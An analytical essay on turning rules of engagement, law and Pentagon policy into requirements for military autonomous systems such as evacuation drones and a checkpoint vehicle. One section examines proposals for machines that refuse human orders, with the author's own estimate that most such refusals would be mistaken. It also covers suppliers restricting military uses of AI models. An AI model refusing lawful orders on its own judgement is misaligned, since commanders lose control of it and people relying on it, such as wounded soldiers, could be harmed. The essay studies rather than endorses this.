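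As long as the medic is in contact with the drone, the right requirement is probably that the medic decides which casualty takes priority. The display can still influence that decision, because it has to list one casualty above the other and a tired medic under fire may simply take the top name. The *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* already adds an estimated chance of survival to the vital signs when it assigns a triage colour, so its designers had to choose how much weight to give that estimate. Lee and colleagues also recommend priority rules that nobody can override, to stop an enemy from redirecting the drone with a faked voice. Such rules are a sensible defence, but they require someone to settle the order of priority before the flight.

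A medical service could elicit the weights its experienced medics use by showing them 50 pairs of casualties like this one, without uniforms, and recording where each medic switches from one patient to the other. This would also show how far the medics differ. If 19 in 20 choose the same patient, the software can recommend that patient with some confidence. If they split 12 to 8, it should show the medic both figures and no ranking. The service's senior medical officers would still have to approve a default for when the link is lost, but they would know which cases depend on it. They would also need to ask about situations the table leaves out, such as whether a drone already on its way to one casualty should turn round when the other gets worse.

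### Whose answers should count

Medics are the right people to ask about w because they have seen what waiting does to the wounded, but they shouldn't decide it alone, since some of them favour their own unit. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants described computers as unbiased more often than they did humans. The software from In the Moment isn't necessarily unbiased, because its users can set it to copy a biased person.

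The commander's values matter because the commander has the authority to set the risk that a mission accepts and is accountable for it. On medical priority, though, an infantry commander knows less than the medics and has a strong interest in getting particular soldiers back.

The public has a claim because the force acts in its name. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems*, writes that the use of such systems rests on a "delegated mandate from states and their societies", and she lists secrecy as a threat to value sensitive design. People can't give a considered view of a system they aren't allowed to know about. A force can partly avoid this problem by asking about a generic drone, as the Australian study did, but the answers may not apply to the classified system. Survey results also don't transfer well between countries. Many Australians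 explained their choices by their country's distance from its allies, a reason that would make little sense in Belgium.

Surveys of values have mostly missed the civilians who live where the system will operate, who bear much of the risk and are the hardest to reach. Verdiesen's main sample came from a defence ministry, and the 1,980 participants were residents of a country at peace. Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context*, consulted more than 200 people for a Dutch project, including soldiers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and campaigners. They argue that a force has to balance what these systems can do against the values of "the society it serves", which leaves out the society it operates in. A design team cannot survey a village before a surprise operation, but it can interview refugees, aid workers and people who lived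 through earlier deployments, and ask what a hovering drone or a loudspeaker meant to them.

Averaging the groups' answers is a poor way to resolve disagreements between them. If the public wants a human to approve every strike and the crew wants no approvals, a system that requests approval for every second strike would satisfy neither group. A majority in any group also cannot permit what the law or a higher command has forbidden, though a survey may give headquarters a reason to tighten a rule.

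Asking people for their reasons sometimes reduces the conflict between them. Suppose that checkpoint guards want a drone to shine its searchlight on every approaching car, and local drivers dread it. The guards may mainly want early warning, and the drivers may mainly fear being blinded and then shot for swerving. A dim light that comes on farther from the checkpoint might satisfy both groups. If no such design exists, a responsible authority has to choose between the two groups' needs, and it should know the drivers' objection when it does.

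## Who writes, approves and answers for a machine's rules

A survey of guards and drivers can inform the rules for a checkpoint machine, but someone in the chain of command has to issue them. A legal adviser, an engineer and an operator also handle each rule, and any of them can change its meaning, sometimes without changing its wording.

Under the perimeter rule, "The platform may not pursue anyone beyond the perimeter without authorisation." The commander who issued it confirmed that only the platform's own position counted, and engineers built a vehicle that stops before the 100-metre line. Suppose a second commander takes over six months later and reissues the rule in the same words. She has just agreed with the host state that its police will deal with anyone who leaves the checkpoint. She therefore takes the rule to mean that the unit leaves people alone once they have crossed the line,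 so the runner's position now counts too.

### One sentence, two meanings

The commander may make this change, because it narrows what her unit can do. Vestner explains in an article for the Lieber Institute that ROE usually come with a letter of authority, which lists who may change which parameters at each level of command. But her headquarters would have no reason to notice the change, since she hasn't altered any text or number.

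The commander's legal adviser knows about it because he helped draft the agreement with the host state. He can also change the rule's meaning, for example by advising that filming someone from a distance counts as pursuit. The commander would know about the change because she receives his advice, but the advice probably wouldn't reach the company that maintains the software.

In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, Kwik (2026) puts the developer at the start of a chain that runs through acquisition and evaluation to the commander and the operator. The commander writes a mission rule after the engineers have made their choices, so the software already contains someone's interpretation of the rule's terms.

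A later update can change that interpretation again. The vehicle's authorisation to follow someone ends when it loses track of that person. Suppose an engineer redefines "loses track" from two seconds out of sight to twenty, so that parked lorries no longer interrupt a chase. The vehicle might then come out from behind a lorry following a different man, under the authorisation to follow the first. A test that used the new setting would still pass, so somebody would have to compare the setting with the traceability record to find the problem.

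The operator may never have read the rule, because forces generally don't distribute ROE to all ranks. He learns what the vehicle may do from a card and from its screen. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, quotes the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons as requiring an interface that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status. The checkpoint screen could meet that standard by showing a line at which the vehicle reliably stops. The operator would then reasonably assume that anything the vehicle does on the near side of that line is allowed.

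After the handover, the commander and her lawyer know the new meaning, but the engineers and the operator, who determine what the vehicle does, still work with the old one.

### Rules for operators or rules for a weapon

Despite such problems, Vestner considers ROE a good way to regulate military AI. They already combine political, military and legal considerations, and could include ethical ones, such as how much error is acceptable. They can be specific to each kind of system, with one set for software that manages health care and another for a highly autonomous weapon. Staff can also write them in concrete terms for each mission and change them as events develop.

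ROE can limit where operators may use an AI system and for what tasks. They can also require direct, shared or supervisory human control and specify when a commander must seek legal advice. For the checkpoint vehicle, they might allow supervisory control inside the perimeter, require direct control outside it, and require the commander to consult her legal adviser before the vehicle follows a child.

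Such rules work because they mostly govern how people use or supervise a machine, not how the machine recognises a child. ROE are also quicker to change than software. A commander can redefine "pursue" in a minute, but an engineer may need weeks to implement and test the new definition. Vestner bases his case on how well ROE match the needs policymakers have identified, and he doesn't report a trial of ROE written for an AI system.

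Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, agrees that the classic concept of ROE can cope. But in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), he argues that forces may eventually have to move from operator-oriented to weapon-specific rules. Current ROE regulate a weapon's effects and use, and leave its operation to training. For example, a directive may ban artillery fire without an observer, but it doesn't explain how an observer should contact the gunners or how the gunners should aim. ROE also normally leave out the general duties of necessity and proportionality, because everyone understands that these apply to all use of force.

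A machine has only the knowledge that somebody has built into it, which is a good reason to write more down. It is less clear that the extra detail belongs in the ROE. A force with 12 autonomous systems and 30 relevant rules might need up to 360 system-specific versions, and would have to check 12 of them whenever a commander changed one rule. Software updates would make some versions obsolete within weeks, and commanders would probably stop reading them.

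A better arrangement would keep the ROE short and addressed to people, and add an annex for each system that records how its software implements each rule. Tactical directives already regulate particular weapon systems, so they could hold these annexes. The second commander could then have learned from a single page that "beyond the perimeter" meant the position of the vehicle.

### When a changed machine needs a new legal review

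Government lawyers also examine equipment before a force uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel aren't parties but conduct such reviews as national policy, as Goussac and Liivoja (2026) explain in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*. The United States sees too little evidence that customary law requires them, according to the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War*.

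Reviews can produce new rules. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how a reviewer may approve a weapon on conditions that staff then write into the ROE and training. If a reviewer approves a vehicle only for dry roads, for example, staff have to include that condition in the ROE for every deployment, or a later commander may use the vehicle on wet roads.

The checkpoint vehicle might never get an Article 36 review, because it isn't a weapon. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, conclude that even software that recommends strikes is neither a means nor a method of attack if a commander makes the decision. Goussac and Liivoja find a broader basis for reviews in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which commits states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. This duty isn't limited to weapons or to the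 period before a system enters service. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), the two lawyers recommend asking whether international law regulates any of a system's functions. The vehicle would qualify for review under that test because it films civilians and gives them orders.

Most reviews take place at a fixed point, while software may change every month. Goussac and Liivoja ask when a modification makes a system new enough to need another review. Belgium reviews weapons already in its arsenal if a modification alters their function, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Legal review of new weapons* (2016). This test works well for an added accessory but is harder to apply to a changed number in the software, because the function keeps the same name.

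Civilian law offers a useful model. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems that continue to learn. A provider can define the permitted updates and expected changes in performance beforehand, and assessors examine them along with the original system. A "substantial modification" outside those limits triggers a new assessment. The Act exempts military systems, but a defence ministry could adopt the same approach:

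| Change to the checkpoint vehicle | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The perimeter grows from 100 to 150 metres | No new review if the first one covered that distance |
| A new rule file lets the vehicle follow people into a village | New review, because the vehicle will meet different people and different laws may apply |
| Engineers lower the threshold at which it flags someone as hostile | New tests, and a new review if the error rates leave the approved range |
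| The supplier retrains the vision model | New tests on every version, including cases the old model got right |
| The force adds a laser that dazzles drivers | New review, because the vehicle may now be a weapon |

Changing a detector's threshold can matter more than adding new hardware. The detector in the market example flagged about 50 harmless people. If someone lowered that one number, and the share of hostile people the detector found rose from 95% to 99% while the share of others it wrongly flagged rose from 5% to 10%, it would flag 99 harmless people, roughly doubling the number of innocent people at risk.

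Retraining is more difficult to judge because overall accuracy can hide the changes. If the old and new models each misjudge 5% of people, with no overlap, they classify 10% of the crowd differently. A reviewer who saw only that both were 95% accurate would have no reason to look further. Each version therefore needs its own test results, broken down by the kinds of people and objects it is likely to encounter. For AI used in targeting, *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) recommends that reviewers also assess compliance with targeting law, and that technical verification and validation address the systems' unpredictability.

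Vestner suggests that ROE could specify when an algorithm that develops new features needs another legal review. This would give the commander a clear duty, but she could fulfil it only if the supplier told her that the algorithm had changed.

### What a ministry should tell its suppliers

Late legal reviews are expensive. Sari and Evans describe two ways the UK acquires military AI. Traditionally, the Ministry of Defence specifies what it needs and companies bid to supply it. The ministry's lawyers first review a weapon when the ministry commits money to its development. Increasingly, companies develop products with private investment before offering them for sale, so the lawyers may not see a design until it is nearly finished. If they find a serious fault, the ministry can pay for a redesign, restrict how the force uses the system or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect pressure to cut legal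 corners to grow with the force's need for the system.

They urge the ministry to separate legal demands from ethical ones and to give industry detailed expectations early. The ministry's directive on AI, JSP 936, contains almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Its ethical principle of human-centricity requires the effects on everyone concerned, including people the force attacks, to be "as positive as possible". The law permits attacks on enemy combatants without that justification. A supplier who can't tell the two kinds of demand apart might build in a restriction that the law doesn't require, or treat a legal duty as one value to balance against others.

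JSP 936 also tells companies to get their own legal advice on developing their products. Sari and Evans accept this for matters such as contracts and patents, but argue that only the government can decide what its own obligations require of a system. Most British AI companies are small, and many have no lawyers on staff. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) found hardly any references to the law of armed conflict even on the websites and recruitment pages of large suppliers, including Palantir and BAE Systems. Yet suppliers influence compliance whenever they choose training data or set the threshold at which software classifies something as a target.

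In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. The numbers are hard to choose. Sari and Evans point out that nobody agrees whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The right number also varies from place to place.

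A ministry could avoid this problem by publishing requirements for how suppliers handle thresholds and leaving the values to be set for each mission. For example, it could require suppliers to make every threshold adjustable, report the error rates at each setting, and show operators how uncertain the system is. Start-ups would then know what to build, even though no single value suits every operation.

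Sari and Evans document the imbalance in JSP 936 well, but they base their warning about wasted money on how procurement works, and don't identify a system that the ministry had to redesign for legal reasons. The ministry's weapons lawyers already try to advise early, but they have no mandate to deal with start-ups and little spare capacity. Sari and Evans want to give them that mandate and more capacity, which would cost little compared with the money that could be wasted.

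### Secret rules and secret software

No defence ministry will publish everything its suppliers want to know. Cole and colleagues report that almost all the reviewers of the Sanremo handbook believed real ROE must be classified. They had good reason, since an opponent who knows the rules can exploit them.

Secrecy also makes ROE hard to discuss among allies. According to the handbook's preface, officers from several countries who came to the US Naval War College either knew little about ROE or knew a classified set that they couldn't share. The drafters wrote their menu to solve this problem. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is another public guide for training, exercises and operations. An engineer without a security clearance can learn from these guides what a rule looks like, but not which rules the vehicle will have to follow.

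Goussac and Liivoja list classification, companies' trade secrets and fear of liability among the reasons a state's legal reviewers may not get the information they need. In the worst case, the engineer cannot read the rule, the lawyer cannot inspect the model, and the tester can do neither.

A supplier can test the vehicle with perimeters of 50, 100, 200 and 400 metres without learning which one the force uses, and the force can mix invented rules with real ones. But the supplier can't prepare for a kind of rule it has never considered, such as a duty to stop filming people once they leave the area. A cleared team within the force has to test for rules like that.

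Outsiders have even less information. If the vehicle follows someone into a village, a journalist can't tell whether it broke a strict rule or obeyed a permissive one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that licensing, contracts and private suppliers create further problems for transparency and accountability. According to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), legal reviews are meant to assure the public and allies, as well as soldiers, that British weapons are lawful.

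Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states disclose when and how they conduct reviews, and against which standards, while keeping the results secret. Outsiders could then notice if a state never reviews software updates, but not if a commander and an engineer disagree about the meaning of the word "beyond". Finding that disagreement would require an inspector who can read both the rules of engagement and the software's settings.

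### Rules that software executes

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes executable clauses that would keep the lawyer's text and the engineer's code together. In its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a planner writes a mission order in the usual format and pairs paragraphs with programmable rules. Each rule specifies a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the machine must give. Before the machine acts, a program called the legal interlock checks the action and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a named officer.

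This could have helped the second commander. When she approved the order, she would have seen the code beside the sentence and could have noticed that the code tested only the vehicle's position. The system would also record which version of a rule applied to each action and who had approved that version. If somebody retrained the vehicle's model without permission, a later check would detect the change and could cancel the vehicle's authority to act.

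The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional rescue drone in the mountains. An onboard chip enforces four of the rules even when the radio link fails, and a remote server applies two more to the drone's records after it reconnects. If the link stays down, the drone's authority ends at limits the planner set before launch. But a drone in flight can't simply stop, so the planner still has to decide whether it should then land, hover or fly home.

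The example is only an illustration, and AULA has no published test results. Supercomputer simulations are comparing the harm AI agents cause with and without it. The paper presents several of AULA's guarantees as design claims that still need a formal specification, and leaves measurements of delay to a later publication. For now, the best evidence comes from other work, such as the SLEEC studies, in which software found real conflicts between explicit rules.

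According to the paper, poor drafting "can cause more harm than it prevents", and an officer who approves an action without thinking leaves a clear record but doesn't make the action any safer. Commanders and legal officers would still have to judge distinction and proportionality, and a weapon that used AULA would still need an Article 36 review. Executable rules therefore seem most promising for areas, times and permissions, where a legal officer can check the code against a few worked examples.

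### A machine that declines an order

AULA would stop a machine from going beyond its orders. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), ask whether a machine should also refuse a person's orders. They propose "robot rules of engagement", a series of checks in which separate systems each make one determination. The machine would continuously verify the target and assess proportionality. It would also look for signs that human flaws, such as a desire for revenge, had motivated the order.

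They argue that once such a machine exists, the duty to take feasible precautions may require commanders to use it, because it could prevent mistakes. They compare it with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error. In a footnote, they give the counterexample of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose entire fleet was grounded in 2019 because of a malfunctioning anti-stall system.

The machine would need a legal standard for refusing orders, and countries have different ones. According to Grimal and Pollard, US rules allow a soldier to disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. The same machine would therefore have to refuse more orders in the German army than in the American one. The proposal goes further than the US standard because the machine should reject even a lawful order if it detects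 human error, whereas a US soldier would have to obey a lawful order even from an angry officer.

Mistaken refusals are another problem. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that the machine refuses 95% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. In 1,000 orders, it would refuse about one unlawful order and ten lawful ones, so more than 90% of its refusals would be wrong. That might be acceptable if a refusal only meant that a second officer had to confirm the order. Although holding fire is often the safer choice for an armed machine, a final refusal would be unacceptable if the order was to evacuate a wounded soldier, who could die if the ambulance drone stayed on the ground.

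Grimal and Pollard support their proposal with legal analysis and hypothetical scenarios, including nuclear launches. They assume future machines that people might consider conscious. A modest version, in which software pauses and explains which rule an order appears to break, doesn't depend on that assumption. Language models can already do this for written rules, though a commercial model may also refuse for reasons its supplier chose. There is little evidence that a machine could reliably detect when an officer's order is motivated by revenge, so I would leave that check out.

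### When the vehicle meets its requirement and the unit breaks its rule

Suppose a man runs from the second commander's checkpoint and crosses the line. The vehicle stops where it should but keeps broadcasting orders to halt over its loudspeaker. He turns back across the road, and a car hits him. The vehicle met its stopping requirement, but the unit broke the rule as the commander meant it.

*The commander.* The Pentagon's directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and follow the applicable ROE. The same standard makes sense for an unarmed vehicle. If the commander received but didn't read a record showing that the software tested only the vehicle's position, much of the fault is hers. If nobody gave her the record, more of the fault lies with those who organised the handover. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Australian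 policy requires an identifiable accountable officer for each AI-enabled function and a document for every transfer of that role. Such a document would have prevented the accident only if it had explained what "beyond the perimeter" meant.

*The operator.* In a monograph on how US forces should employ autonomous weapons, Deveraux (2026) proposes a framework of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, in which operators answer for the missions they authorise. Holding operators responsible is fair if they know the restrictions and can act on them. This operator could have switched off the loudspeaker, but nothing on his card or screen gave him a reason to. If the commander had told him about the agreement with the police, the operator would share the blame.

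The developer delivered what the contract required. Goussac and Boulanin note that the contract also determines who is accountable for certain risks and failures. A ministry that wants suppliers to report ambiguous rules should therefore write that duty into the contract. A developer that noticed the ambiguity and kept quiet would deserve more blame than one that asked and got an answer. Criminal liability is unlikely here. In Britain, a supplier's employees can commit an offence by helping someone commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, but a misread perimeter is far less serious than such a breach.

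*The state.* The law of armed conflict binds the state regardless of its contracts, and a company's acts can count as the state's own if the company was following the state's instructions or under its control. But breaking a rule of engagement isn't necessarily unlawful, because these rules are often stricter than the law. In this case the force may have broken its agreement with the host state without violating the law of armed conflict. The host state would complain to the force's government, which couldn't answer the complaint by citing a successful stopping test.

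The commander's position is more serious when lethal force is involved. Sari and Evans analyse a fictional case from a British government toolkit, in which a commander orders an urgent strike recommended by a computer. The computer's data or analysis about civilian movements is flawed, and the strike causes excessive harm. The toolkit's commentary raises the question of whether the commander or the developers are responsible. Sari and Evans reply that the law protects a commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake, but not one who relied on the recommendation without understanding the reasons for it or considering other available information.

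Commanders may rely on the work of developers, testers and reviewers, where that is reasonable, instead of testing the software themselves. A good test record can therefore help to show that a commander took proper care, but it helps much less if the testers interpreted the rule differently from the commander.

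## When military policy changes or states disagree

The second commander reinterpreted one rule at one checkpoint. Governments also change the higher-level norms behind such rules, and in 2026 the United States did so repeatedly. The Pentagon issued a new AI strategy in January and approved new targeting doctrine in April. In June the president ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and in September it shortened its approval process for counter-drone equipment. Vehicles and missiles can stay in service for decades, so a requirement will often last longer than the norm it came from.

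The assumption that existing norms are a stable source of requirements holds best for the law. The wording of Additional Protocol I's rules on distinction and proportionality hasn't changed since 1977. National policy is much less stable, and mission ROE are designed to change because commanders need to adapt them to events.

### What has to change in the machine

When a rule changes, whether the machine needs a new setting or a new design depends more on whether it can already follow the new rule, and has been tested doing so, than on whether the change is in ROE or in law.

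| Change | Kind of norm | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| The perimeter moves from 100 to 150 metres | Mission ROE | A setting, if the tests covered that distance |
| The vehicle must stop filming people who have left the area | Mission ROE | The design, unless the software can already do this |
| An operator must approve each target of a weapon that can already wait for approval | Policy | A setting |
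| No supplier may be able to switch off a military AI system | Policy | The design, if the supplier runs the system on its own servers |
| Reviewers must approve counter-drone equipment faster | Policy | Neither |
| A treaty bans weapons that target people | Law | The design of an automatic sentry gun, but nothing in a system that only shoots down missiles |

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the counter-drone memo on 28 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it does not change the rules on operational use. Legal reviewers get ten days to assess a weapon, and non-weapon equipment, such as a passive sensor, no longer faces extensive review. Operators may also use some systems under interim approvals while staff finish the paperwork. None of this requires an engineer to change anything, but if the paperwork includes the traceability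 record, a unit could use a system for weeks before anyone records which rule each setting implements.

Engineers can prepare for future changes by making some settings adjustable, but probably only those that commanders often change, such as distances, times and approvals. If everything is adjustable, the system quickly becomes hard to test. Six settings with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take more than 1.2 million runs. A team can skip most of the combinations if the settings don't affect one another, but it first has to show that they don't.

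### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons sets requirements for the weapons as well as their users. The first version dates from 2012, and the latest public text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match their intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing.

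The limits on time and area translate well into requirements. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. If a commander limits one to 20 minutes and a box of two kilometres by three, a tester can check whether it ever attacks after the 20 minutes or outside the box. Under the directive, the munition also has to break off if it reaches either limit without a radio link, because no operator can give it further input. The perimeter rule did not settle what the checkpoint vehicle should do in the equivalent situation.

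The word "appropriate" is harder to translate into a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calls it a flexible term. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons implies that a person need not approve each shot. An operator may instead exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where to send the weapon and what it may attack. To verify that a design meets the requirement, three senior officials must agree that it leaves enough room for judgement, once before formal development and again before fielding.

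Some weapons don't need that review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on intention, because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous through policy alone. A new policy could therefore allow such a weapon to become autonomous with a change of setting, although testers may have tried it only in the mode that the old policy allowed. The directive partly guards against this. It generally requires a senior review when a force turns an existing weapon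 into an autonomous one. It requires another if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later differ substantially from those that officials approved.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover the checkpoint vehicle or the evacuation planner. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, a targeting program could become subject to all these design requirements without any change to its code.

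The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. Tan wrote in July that the update was still pending, and no new version appears to have been published since, so the 2023 text is still the one to work from. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned about a rushed revision and asked how the department would protect troops and allies if it compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. With annual reviews, a weapon that takes five years to develop could pass its first senior review under one version of the directive and its second under a version several revisions later.

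Even an unchanged policy may not reach the engineers. Under the directive, senior officials are supposed to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the Pentagon's ethical principles on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six tenets of responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The audit's director noted that the tenets come from a memo, which doesn't have the force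 of a department instruction.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the requirement for human judgement into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would look like. A weapon that met the Pentagon directive's requirement would probably need no changes to meet the statutory one. But if the bill passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by reissuing its own policy, so a designer could rely on it for longer.

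### The January memo and the April doctrine

Later evidence indicates that the requirement for human judgement stayed in force after the Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026. On 26 March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the 2023 directive, which contains the requirement, as current policy, and in June both Bloomberg and the Arms Control Association reported that the directive's human-judgement clause applied. Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement, but a strategy memo can leave out a phrase without repealing the directive that contains it. The memo does give priority to adopting AI quickly, which may influence a programme manager, but an engineer who deleted the requirement in January would have been wrong.

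The targeting doctrine is a clearer sign of where policy may be heading. The Pentagon approved the new edition in April without announcing it, and only the 2018 version is still public. Bloomberg reviewed the new text for a story that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter on the future, the drafters describe current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. They foresee a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and think the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. They also warn against over-reliance on AI and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but don't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the ROE.

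When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The official's reply and the chapter can both be true, because the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future.

For a designer, the main difference between the two arrangements is what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose a system proposes 30 strikes an hour and an operator needs three minutes to examine each, so he can examine only 20. The other ten wait if a person has to initiate each strike, but go ahead unexamined if the system initiates them and the person monitors. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, the second arrangement would produce a wrong strike every two hours on average, even if the operator caught every error in the proposals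 he examined.

In software, the change might be a single setting that determines what happens when a timer runs out. But a detector good enough to make suggestions may be far too unreliable to act on its own, so the change also requires new error limits, new tests and perhaps more operators. The designers could require the system to hold each strike until somebody has examined it, but this would lose most of the speed that the drafters hoped to gain.

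### "Any lawful use"

If policy can change this quickly, a company that sells AI to the military can't know what its product will be used for in two years. This uncertainty was part of the background to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, but refused to let the military use it in fully autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the technology not yet reliable enough, and the company held that humans should make the final decision to use force.

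The government wanted suppliers to accept the phrase "any lawful use". Human Rights Watch reports that Hegseth directed the department on 27 February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that he soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted the phrase.

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk in two courts. In San Francisco, a judge temporarily blocked the designation in March and rejected the "Orwellian notion" behind it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). In Washington, three appeal judges refused in April to suspend it. They wrote that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while suspending the designation would mean judges managing how the military obtains vital AI, as *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting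 of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes each side's case at a hearing in May. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust. She saw a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the department had needed to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that accompanied C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

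The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, and lawfulness alone isn't enough to specify what a system should do. ROE are usually narrower than the law, so a planner that treated every lawful route as open would have chosen one through Bravo's waters. The law also doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. The president's June memorandum itself requires AI systems to follow government policies and guidance as well as the law.

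The meaning of "any lawful use" also changes when the law changes. Directive 3000.09 is policy, so a use that breaches its requirement for human judgement isn't unlawful for that reason alone. If Congress passes the Senate committee's text, the same use could become unlawful, and a contract for "any lawful use" would then permit less than it did when the company signed it.

The gap doesn't necessarily mean that suppliers should fill it. The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, through the chain of command, should decide how armed forces fight. A commander also can't plan around a restriction that a company might add halfway through a campaign. But suppliers know things about their products that the customer doesn't, and a company is normally free to decide what it sells.

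Amodei's reliability argument should be treated differently from the company's insistence on a human decision, because reliability is a matter of evidence. A supplier that has tested a model only for summarising reports should say so, and the specification should include that limit until somebody produces better test results. This fits the directive, which already requires commanders to use weapon systems consistently with their design and testing. Whether a human should make the final decision even if the machine is reliable is a question of values, on which a supplier has no special authority. The supplier can still decline to sell a model for use without that human decision, but it should do so openly and before signing a contract, so that the military can choose another product.

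The June memorandum goes further by requiring contractual clauses or other means to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether approval would also make an emergency off switch acceptable. The requirement should prevent a company from cutting off a system in the middle of a battle, but it could also delay a safety fix if the supplier finds a dangerous fault while the approving official is away.

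A refusal that the supplier trained into a model before delivery is another unclear case, because the supplier no longer has to do anything to prevent the use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that wish to limit government use. The memorandum itself refers to companies with a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, and it allows exceptions of up to a year.

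### Partners who share one platform

Allies also set different standards for human control, according to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles require appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", but Australia wasn't among them. Nobody can test these phrases as they stand, so two partners might accept the same control screen under different standards, or share a standard and disagree about whether the screen meets it.

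When countries share a drone, the obvious policy is to follow the strictest rule on every point. If Rᵢ is the set of actions that partner i permits, the drone may do only what lies in

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

A drone can often follow every partner's rules at once. If one partner requires an operator's approval before the drone enters a village and another doesn't, asking for approval satisfies both and only adds a delay. But there may be no way of doing the task that all partners allow. Suppose one partner forbids flight below 150 metres over civilians, and another forbids flight above 120 metres to keep the drone clear of helicopters. The drone then can't fly over the village. Keeping it on the ground breaks neither rule, so this may be acceptable if nobody has a duty to send it.

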